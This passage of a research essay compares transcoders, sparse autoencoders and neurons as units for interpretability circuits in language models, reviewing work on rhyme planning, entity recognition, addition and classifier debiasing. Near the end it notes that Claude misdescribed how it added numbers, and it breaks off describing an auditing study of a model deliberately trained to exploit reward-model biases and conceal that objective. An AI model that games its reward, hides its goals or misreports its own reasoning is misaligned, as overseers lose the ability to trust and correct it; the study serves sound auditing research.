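| AUROC with one unit | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| AUROC with eight units | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Strongest example contains the word pair | 0.0% | 75.6% |

A classifier using eight neurons detects the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons do contain the information. But no single neuron represents a pair, whereas the transcoder usually has a feature that could be labelled with it. This matters for circuits that begin with a name. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues found a layer 1 feature that had already identified the two tokens of his name. With neurons, a researcher would probably have had to recognise a combination of several, each of which also responds to other things.

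Not every transcoder has this advantage. With an ordinary TopK transcoder on Qwen 3 4B, the strongest example contained the pair for only 2.6% of pairs, compared with 21.7% for a variant that also trains smaller subsets of its features to work on their own. The model matters too. Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into many small ones and use only a few per token, which gives them many more neurons that can specialise. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the neurons of these small MLPs reached 20.1% without any dictionary.

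A smaller example shows how a transcoder can separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, but none represents only red, and one also responds to "transparent". The transcoder has features that each combine two to four neurons and respond to red much more selectively. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve real polysemanticity.

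An automated test of interpretability shows a similar pattern. A language model is given ten text excerpts for each of two units and must match a new excerpt to one of them. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came only from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range of activations. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be convincing but not fit a prompt on which the neuron is only moderately active.

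The most direct evidence against neurons comes from attribution graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed replacement scores on 30 prompts while varying how many units per token the graph could use. In the practical range of 10 to 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Some transcoders can therefore explain more of the output than neurons with the same number of units.

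Neuron graphs were still useful, and the researchers used one to look for the causes of distress-like behaviour in Gemma 3 27B, such as repeated apologies after a user rejects its answers to an impossible puzzle. They took neurons that the graph connected to this behaviour and asked another language model which of them would respond to emotional disturbance, which left 41 neurons. Multiplying their output weights by −4 reduced the share of conversations rated as clearly distressed from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. The researchers used the graph to find neurons that nobody had linked to the behaviour before, although they knew what kind of neuron they wanted.

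### How much of the credit moves

The cross-layer design has the weakest claim to having been necessary for the findings. Per-layer transcoders explained each step almost as well in the one pair of graphs with published scores, and they were competitive on some metrics for the same amount of compute. They would probably have revealed many of the same intermediate steps. The cross-layer transcoder deserves credit mainly for making graphs shorter and easier to follow. That could affect whether a researcher notices a step, but some of the simplification may come from leaving out steps the model really takes.

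Sparse dictionaries in general also deserve somewhat less credit, mostly for findings in late layers and for mechanisms that a few neurons already represent well. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, earlier researchers had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching these off reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output, and removing them reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Most of these features were copies of the neurons. Either set of units would have led researchers to roughly the same mechanism, so the dictionary deserves little but-for credit for the finding.

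Less credit moves for circuits that depend on early layers, on names and phrases, or on keeping a graph small enough to read. These needs are common, since many factual prompts begin with a name of several tokens and a person has to inspect every graph. Neurons might still be sufficient in principle, but the extra work of finding and grouping them could prevent people from interpreting the graph and making the discovery. No experiment has measured this, because none of the comparisons gave people graphs made of different units and counted what they found.

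These results also can't be converted into a percentage of discoveries lost. A fall in replacement score from 0.61 to 0.37 doesn't mean a researcher would make 39% fewer discoveries, and a neuron circuit for verb agreement is weak evidence about how hard it would be to find planning in poetry.

Sparse autoencoders don't gain any of the credit that transcoders lose. The comparisons that measured circuits included the following units:

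| Study | Cross-layer transcoders | Per-layer transcoders | Sparse autoencoders | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, replacement scores | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues, verb agreement | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Autoencoders and transcoders never appear in the same row. The studies comparing each with neurons used different models, different ways of selecting neurons and different measures, so we can't combine their findings, that autoencoders match neurons and that neurons nearly match transcoders, to conclude that autoencoders nearly match transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two autoencoders on MLP outputs and found that neuron features made up most of the features that recurred in both. They suggest that such autoencoders may be a more promising basis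 for attribution graphs than transcoders, because they need less compute and learn fewer copies of neurons.

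## Circuits found with sparse autoencoders and no transcoder

Researchers were tracing circuits with sparse autoencoders a year before Anthropic published its attribution graphs, and some have continued since. These results used no transcoders, so they are the fairest measure of how much credit sparse autoencoders should get for circuit work.

### Sparse feature circuits

The approach goes back to Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. (The first author is the Sam Marks who later questioned what the probing results say about sparse autoencoders.) They trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. One autoencoder covered the token embeddings, and each layer had three more, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each autoencoder splits an activation vector $x$ into features and an error:

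$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The researchers replaced $x$ in the model with the right-hand side. The two sides are equal, so the output stays the same, but the features and errors are now steps in the computation, which let the researchers measure the effect of each. This method therefore already included error nodes, which Anthropic later used in attribution graphs.

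Their main test was the subject-verb agreement task that Arora and colleagues later reused, with paired inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric $m$ is the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other. A node's effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first sentence but the node takes its value from the second. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every node, so the researchers estimated it. The cheapest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of $m$ by the change in the node:

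$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Attribution patching can be inaccurate when the slope changes between the two values of $a$. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$, and $a$ is 0 on the first sentence and 2 on the second. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives 0. With integrated gradients at ten points between the two values, five of the slopes are 1 and five are 0, so the average slope is 0.5, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. In Pythia, attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then did the same for edges.

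They scored circuits by faithfulness and completeness, the two tests that Arora and colleagues later used as well. For a circuit $C$, the formula is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. The final version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) adds results for Gemma 2 2B, with autoencoders that Google had released:

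| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder nodes that explain most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| "Neurons" needed to explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit that the researchers read closely | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Removing a few autoencoder nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, whereas the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

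The first two rows overstate how well the autoencoders perform because the circuits include error nodes. Each error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP autoencoders did moderate damage, but removing those of the residual-stream autoencoders severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach.

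This is unsurprising given the quality figures for the Pythia autoencoders. Replacing a single layer's attention output with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.01 to 0.05, and replacing an MLP output raised it by 0.06 to 0.15. For the residual stream, the increase was 0.24 to 0.58, even though the autoencoders there explained 85 to 96% of the variance. Later layers get all their information about the text through the residual stream, so a small error there can remove a lot of what they use. Some of these circuits' faithfulness therefore comes from parts that nobody can interpret.

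The neurons were also a weak baseline. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates of the residual stream and of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues corrected this choice of units as a step toward matching autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The same weakness affects a comparison of interpretability, in which raters gave the neurons in the agreement circuit an average score of 30 out of 100 and the features 62. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, which might make the absolute scores unusual, but they judged both kinds of unit.

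On a prompt such as "The girl that the teacher sees", some of the circuits' features detect the number of the main subject and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect the end of the relative clause, and the model moves the subject's number there before predicting the verb. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. In Pythia, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") shares more than 85% of its features with the one for relative clauses, so the model treats the two structures in much the same way. These are real findings about a mechanism, but they come from the small circuits in the last two rows of the table, which account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

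The researchers chose subject-verb agreement in advance, so that experiment gives little evidence about whether autoencoders can reveal something unexpected. In a second experiment, which was a better test, Marks and colleagues sorted a large body of text into thousands of clusters according to what happened inside Pythia when it predicted the next token, and computed a circuit for each cluster automatically. One cluster contained places where the next word is "to", as in "asked to". The circuit for this seemingly single behaviour had two separate mechanisms, one for words that can come directly before an infinitive and one for objects that can, as in "direct the user to". In another cluster, where the model continues a numbered sequence, general features for counting up worked together with narrow ones that copy a particular number from earlier in the text. Nobody had specified these mechanisms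 beforehand. However, most of the thousands of circuits have no labels, and the researchers call evaluating them an open problem.

### What an edge means in these circuits

To estimate how much an earlier node $u$ affects the output through a later node $d$, Marks and colleagues compute

$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

(Between two residual-stream nodes, they also subtract any effect that runs through the nodes between them.) The middle factor depends on the input, and it changed sign in the earlier example of an MLP that computes an absolute difference. The researchers average the result over many pairs of sentences, so opposite signs can cancel out, as they did in that example. A transcoder's fixed weights avoid this. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that these weights, combined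 with frozen attention, make the graph for a given input exactly linear.

To make their edges exact, attribution graphs treat attention patterns as constants, so they leave out a feature's effect on where the model attends. Sparse feature circuits take gradients through the original attention layers, so an edge between autoencoder features can include that effect, although it doesn't separate it from the information that attention then moves. These edges estimate how a change in the subject's number reaches the verb, on average over a dataset, while the edges in an attribution graph break down the input to a feature on one prompt.

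The published tests don't measure how accurate the autoencoder edges are. Faithfulness and completeness depend only on which nodes the researchers remove, so a circuit with the right nodes would get the same scores even if its edges were wrong.

### Removing a classifier's bias

To show that their circuits were useful, Marks and colleagues also developed SHIFT, a method for removing an unwanted influence from a classifier without labelled data that isolates that influence. A researcher computes the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, examines every feature in it, and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task.

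They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still be right every time. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the circuit for the Pythia classifier, the researchers judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant, many of them features for gendered words, and in the circuit for Gemma they rejected 43 of 46. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data with these features switched off. Each cell gives the accuracy on all test data, followed by the accuracy for whichever combination of gender and profession did worst:

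| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9%, 24.4% | 67.7%, 18.2% |
| Removing neurons selected with unbiased labels | 75.5%, 41.5% | 65.1%, 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3%, 67.7% | 90.2%, 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5%, 76.0% | 76.0%, 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1%, 89.0% | 95.0%, 92.9% |
| Training on unbiased labels | 93.0%, 91.9% | 95.0%, 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on unbiased labels from the start. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the researchers' choice of features mattered. They gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret hardly any. The strongest competitor was the concept bottleneck, a classifier that sees only how similar a text's representation is to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It needs no autoencoder, and on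 Gemma it did better than SHIFT did without retraining.

SHIFT's success is weaker evidence about circuits than the name "feature circuit" suggests, because SHIFT uses the list of influential features and people's interpretations of them, but not the edges between features. One could therefore get the same result from a ranking of features, without tracing how they act on each other.

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, found that the task doesn't require an autoencoder either. The researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased training data, then trained an ordinary linear probe on layer 1 of Pythia. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. They also repeated SHIFT with only the 10 rejected features from the embedding autoencoder, which reads single words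 before the model has processed them. Accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group, not far below the scores for all 55 features. With only the other 45, accuracy in the worst group was 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's benefit for the worst group therefore came from removing embedding features, which has roughly the same effect as deleting words.

The baseline is a little less impressive at layer 4, where Marks and colleagues had trained their classifier, because deleting words gave an accuracy of only 86.5% there. If someone chose layer 1 because it scored well on the balanced data, they used labels that SHIFT doesn't use. Deleting gendered words also requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem, while a person reading the features could discover this. Even so, gender is an obvious thing to check with biographies of nurses and professors, and the post is right that the dataset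 is too easy to show that SHIFT is needed.

Marks accepted the baseline, but he had never thought that discovering the bias was the impressive part. He was more interested in removing a known bias without labelled data that separates it from the intended signal, and the only other technique he knew of that could work under that restriction was concept bottlenecks. He gave the example of a model that might report either what it believes or what it thinks a person wants to hear, where it could be hard to collect data that tell the two apart. Another commenter doubted that this would come up much, because a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data. Nobody has settled this disagreement, and results on Bias in Bios can't settle it, because a list of words is enough to separate gender from profession in that dataset.

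Later work has used larger models. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026), Shan and Mueller switched off autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B to test whether this could remove stereotypes without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. Switching off features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model recognised names as accurately as before. This task is harder than Bias in Bios, because deleting the names would have destroyed the ability they wanted to keep. However, their main comparison is with features chosen by correlation, which tests how to select features but not whether an autoencoder is the best source of them.

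### Explaining where a model attends

Sparse autoencoders most deserve credit for explaining attention patterns, which attribution graphs built on transcoders leave out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended Anthropic's graphs to explain these patterns, replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of every layer.

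An attention head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of tokens. In a standard attention layer, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that is looking, $x_k$ is the residual stream at the token it might look at, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. An autoencoder writes each residual stream as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum of terms of the form

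$$f_i \, f_j' \, (v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j)$$

plus terms for the constants and errors. Each term tells you how much one feature at the first token and one feature at the second contribute to the score. The product in brackets doesn't depend on the prompt, apart from complications such as normalisation and the encoding of word order. For attention scores, then, autoencoder features have the same convenient property that transcoder features have for MLPs.

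Transcoders could supply part of this too. Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work that broke down attention scores alongside transcoder graphs, for heads that researchers already knew were important. It is harder to find which heads are responsible for a given edge. Two transcoder features may be many layers apart, and information can pass between them through many different sequences of heads. In a model with 16 heads per layer, it can go through any one of them or skip the layer, which gives 17 options per layer and about two trillion paths across ten layers. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Autoencoders on the residual stream solve it by putting features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer and researchers can list each head's contribution.

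They also tried two other solutions. One was a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, and the other combined ordinary transcoders with autoencoders on attention outputs. In both cases, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which autoencoders did better than methods that include transcoders, although it covers only the size of the errors. With autoencoders, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, as described above. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be impossible to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

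The new graphs explain some of the cases where the old ones failed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as the word after "Aunt". When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the input that the first group of heads received from "Sally", the model stopped copying and suggested generic names for aunts. In the question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But because of error nodes, the graph didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

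When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together, and other heads attend from "red" to "banana" because they don't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

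This finding should count as a discovery made with sparse autoencoders. The researchers used the features to identify a mechanism they had not expected, describe what it compares, and test it by changing the features. The evidence comes from a few prompts, and there is no comparison with neurons or probes. It is also uncertain whether part of the finding required the autoencoder. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers had recently found heads that check consistency in open models, using a version of attribution patching on the model's own components. They could also confirm the difference between the two kinds of head from the matrix $W_{QK}$, without any features. Someone could therefore have found the heads without an autoencoder, but would have needed another way to work out that the heads were comparing "banana" with "yellow".

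Two other results suggest that autoencoders are well suited to studying attention. Researchers who trained autoencoders on attention outputs revised a well-known account of how a model picks the right name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Earlier work had concluded that the model tracks the positions of the names, but the features showed that it tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns interactions between features into readable rules, in which a pattern of earlier words makes an output feature more or less likely. It starts with features from before and after the attention layer, and an MLP transcoder doesn't provide both.

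## The headline discoveries one by one

Lindsey and colleagues tried attribution graphs on many prompts and report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of them. Their published case studies come from that quarter, and they call them a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. They think even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each case study is therefore good evidence that the model uses a mechanism on the prompts they examined, but weak evidence about how often it uses that mechanism elsewhere.

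The one-quarter figure is the success rate of a team trained to use attribution graphs and a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It doesn't measure how well the team would have done on the same prompts with neurons or sparse autoencoders. But we can check who supplied each part of a finding, and other researchers had often already published some of the answer.

### Two-step recall

A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. It may also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

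*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) describes a search for the middle step that used no dictionary. Some prompts, for example, were about the mother of a person, such as Stevie Wonder, who was described but not named. The researchers projected the model's hidden activations onto its vocabulary, which shows roughly which words an activation makes more likely, and scored how strongly the later layers pointed to the missing name. Changing a prompt so that it described the right person raised this score about 70% of the time. Random changes would raise it about half the time, so the model seems to take the first step in many cases but not all.

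A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because Johansson is American. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) therefore excludes questions that allow such guesses. It measures how often a model answers the remaining questions correctly when it knows each of the two facts separately.

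Lindsey and colleagues found both the two-step route and a shortcut on the Dallas prompt. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital. Both groups promote "Austin". The shortcut consists of positive edges directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features.

The vocabulary test only works if researchers already know which missing name to look for, whereas a graph can reveal a step nobody thought of. This advantage is small here because anyone would guess Texas. The graph was mainly useful for showing the two routes operating together on one prompt. The cross-layer design was probably not essential, since Arora and colleagues later found a similar step from city to state among neurons.

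The effects of the interventions matched the graph well. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. In the best-known test, they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places that are not US states required activating the new features more strongly.

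Swapping in "California" features makes the model answer Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, so the model must be able to get from a represented state to its capital. The swap doesn't show how much this ability contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough intervention could override the memorised link however much that link normally contributes. The finding did not involve sparse autoencoders.

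### Planning of rhymes

The evidence that language models plan ahead was limited before 2025. Researchers had decoded future words from a model's activations and found that the line break between two paragraphs carries information about the next topic. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its future output, but counting requires no plan. They think a plan must cause the model both to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to write words that lead up to it (backward planning).

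Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the word "rabbit" back through the attribution graph to the line break before the second line. There, features for the rhyming sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise instead, writing most of the line and then picking a last word that rhymed and made sense.

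The researchers also made a graph for the word "like", which comes several words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted features for comparisons. This suggests that the model chose "like" partly because it leads naturally to "a starving rabbit".

To test whether the model planned its rhyme, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. This affected the last word only when they intervened at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit" there and let the model rewrite the whole line, it often built a different sentence that ended in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

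These tests are evidence that the model plans both forward and backward, at least in some poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They don't know whether the model had no plan in the other half or had one that the transcoder failed to capture.

Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On their simple task, in which a model planning to write "accountant" must first write "an", only the largest model reliably chose "an" when needed, and the smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had features for the planned word, but far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

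The researchers found less planning in couplets when they generated 985 first lines and studied how the models completed them. In the larger models, features for the rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line. These models write most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Other features activate when the line is almost over and make the models attend back to the first line, which brings in the rhyme.

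To look for a plan anyway, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from an unrelated couplet. The largest models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. That rate is reasonable evidence of forward planning, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time even without steering. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the second lines written with and without steering, and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering did not make that rhyme more likely. In the largest model, a feature for a specific word is sometimes active shortly before the model writes that word, such as "night" before "in the night", but this is planning only for a short phrase.

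Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, did without a dictionary. They object that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce a study of a closed model, and that cross-layer transcoders are expensive to train. Instead of training one, they averaged a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines with one kind of rhyme, did the same for another kind, and took the difference. To steer from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they used

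$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is an average activation. They added this vector to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

Maar and colleagues tested ten groups of rhymes on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering, except for some of the models that rhyme worst. Steering could also change the words before the rhyme. When a second line had to rhyme with "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

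They tested backward planning by hiding the first line, removing the last word of the second line and letting the model fill it in again. In all the models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance. This suggests the model had shaped the line to suit the rhyme. However, a shared topic could explain some of the effect. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about stars, and "light" is then a natural last word even if the model never planned it.

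Both teams found that models often settle on a rhyme early, but they disagree about backward planning. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at one billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets even at 14 billion. They test the second line differently and steer differently, and both differences may contribute to the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features misses some of them, while the average difference that Maar and colleagues use can include anything that separates the two groups of lines.

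The steering results show that a transcoder isn't needed to confirm that a model plans a rhyme. They are weaker evidence that steering vectors would have been enough to discover the planning, because Maar and colleagues took the idea and the place to look from Anthropic's study and had to choose the groups of rhymes in advance. Anthropic's researchers expected the model to improvise, and the graph led them to a specific word at a specific token. The transcoder and the graph therefore deserve most of the credit for proposing this mechanism, and the discovery didn't involve a sparse autoencoder. It is less clear that the transcoder had to be a cross-layer one. Hanna and Ameisen got weaker results with per-layer transcoders, but that may be because the Qwen models plan less than Claude does.

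### Known and unknown names

Sparse autoencoders have their strongest claim to the finding about known and unknown names. Other researchers had already trained probes on the activations at a name and found that the probes' performance was related to the model's accuracy on questions about that name. They had also linked correct answers to greater attention to the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate whether a model knows a name at all.

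They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest. Google had published autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of these models. For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names. The score of a feature for known names is

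$$s = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names on which the feature fires. For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. They also excluded features that fired often on random text.

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. The unknown-name feature fires on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up variant of the Beatles song. Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether these features affect refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost every time. Preventing all parts of the model from writing in that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name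 direction made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, although its overall effect on refusals was small. Google had trained the autoencoders on the base model, so chat training may have reused an existing mechanism.

The known-name and unknown-name features also affect the attention heads that recall facts. These heads fetch facts about a name and move them to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced their attention to it, while adding the known-name direction increased it. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they could not have shown this effect.

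Lindsey and colleagues say their work corroborates these findings and adds the circuit around the features. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The graphs suggest that the model declines by default. The dialogue format activates "can't answer" features, and a name activates "unknown name" features that strengthen them. When the model recognises Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both groups, so the model can answer "Basketball". Ferrando and colleagues had found features for the two cases, but not this default or how a familiar name overrides it.

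Most interventions supported this account. Boosting the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, including chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words of uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

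The circuit also plausibly explains a natural hallucination. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and took this as a sign that it could name one of his papers.

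The credit is clearly divided here. Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders to find the features, describe them and confirm their effects, about four months before Anthropic published its circuit. Anthropic then used the transcoder and the graph to find the default refusal and its suppression. We don't know whether Ferrando and colleagues needed the autoencoder for their findings. They chose their features using labels for known and unknown names, and they could have used the same labels to get a direction from a linear probe or from the difference between two averages. Their main comparisons are with random features and random directions, which don't rule this out.

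### Addition

The neurons involved in arithmetic were already well understood before Anthropic drew its graph. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as 226 − 68 in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find out which attention heads and MLPs matter, they replaced the activations of whole heads and MLPs with those from other problems. The resulting circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. They then found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, in the MLPs in the second half of the model were enough for accurate answers.

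Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. It adds a little support for the correct answer, 158, and so do other neurons with different rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activate a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts, so some matches may be loose.

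Ameisen and colleagues plotted their transcoder features on sums, as Nikankin and colleagues had done with neurons, and say that their findings broadly agree. They added the connections between the rules. In their graph for 36 + 59, one path gives a last digit of 5 and another gives an approximate sum of 92, which together support 95.

The graph also revealed what the researchers call lookup table features, which respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. There is a mathematical reason to expect them. A feature that reads both numbers directly adds up a contribution $g$ from the first and a contribution $h$ from the second, then fires if the total exceeds a threshold. For any such feature,

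$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its input totals for both exceed the threshold. Those two totals add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these must exceed the threshold too. The feature therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 and can't represent "the sum is 5". The model has to recognise particular combinations first, then group those with the same sum in a later step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this limit comes from the architecture of both the model and the transcoder.

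Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active outside explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 plus 9 fires just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year for that volume is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence that the feature represents an addition than the original sum provided, because the prompt contains no plus sign and no 1959.

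When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of the process they had found.

Nikankin and colleagues deserve the credit for finding, in their study of neurons, that models add with many simple rules. Researchers then used a transcoder and an attribution graph to show how these rules fit together on one problem and to trace the same addition features into other kinds of text. Neurons might have been enough for that too, since the earlier study had found clear rules in them. None of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders.

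### Hidden goals

In 2025 Marks and a different group of colleagues built a game to test whether auditors can discover what a language model is secretly trying to do. They taught a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Separate teams then had to work out what was wrong, using tools that included conversations with the model, interpretability methods and searches of the training data.

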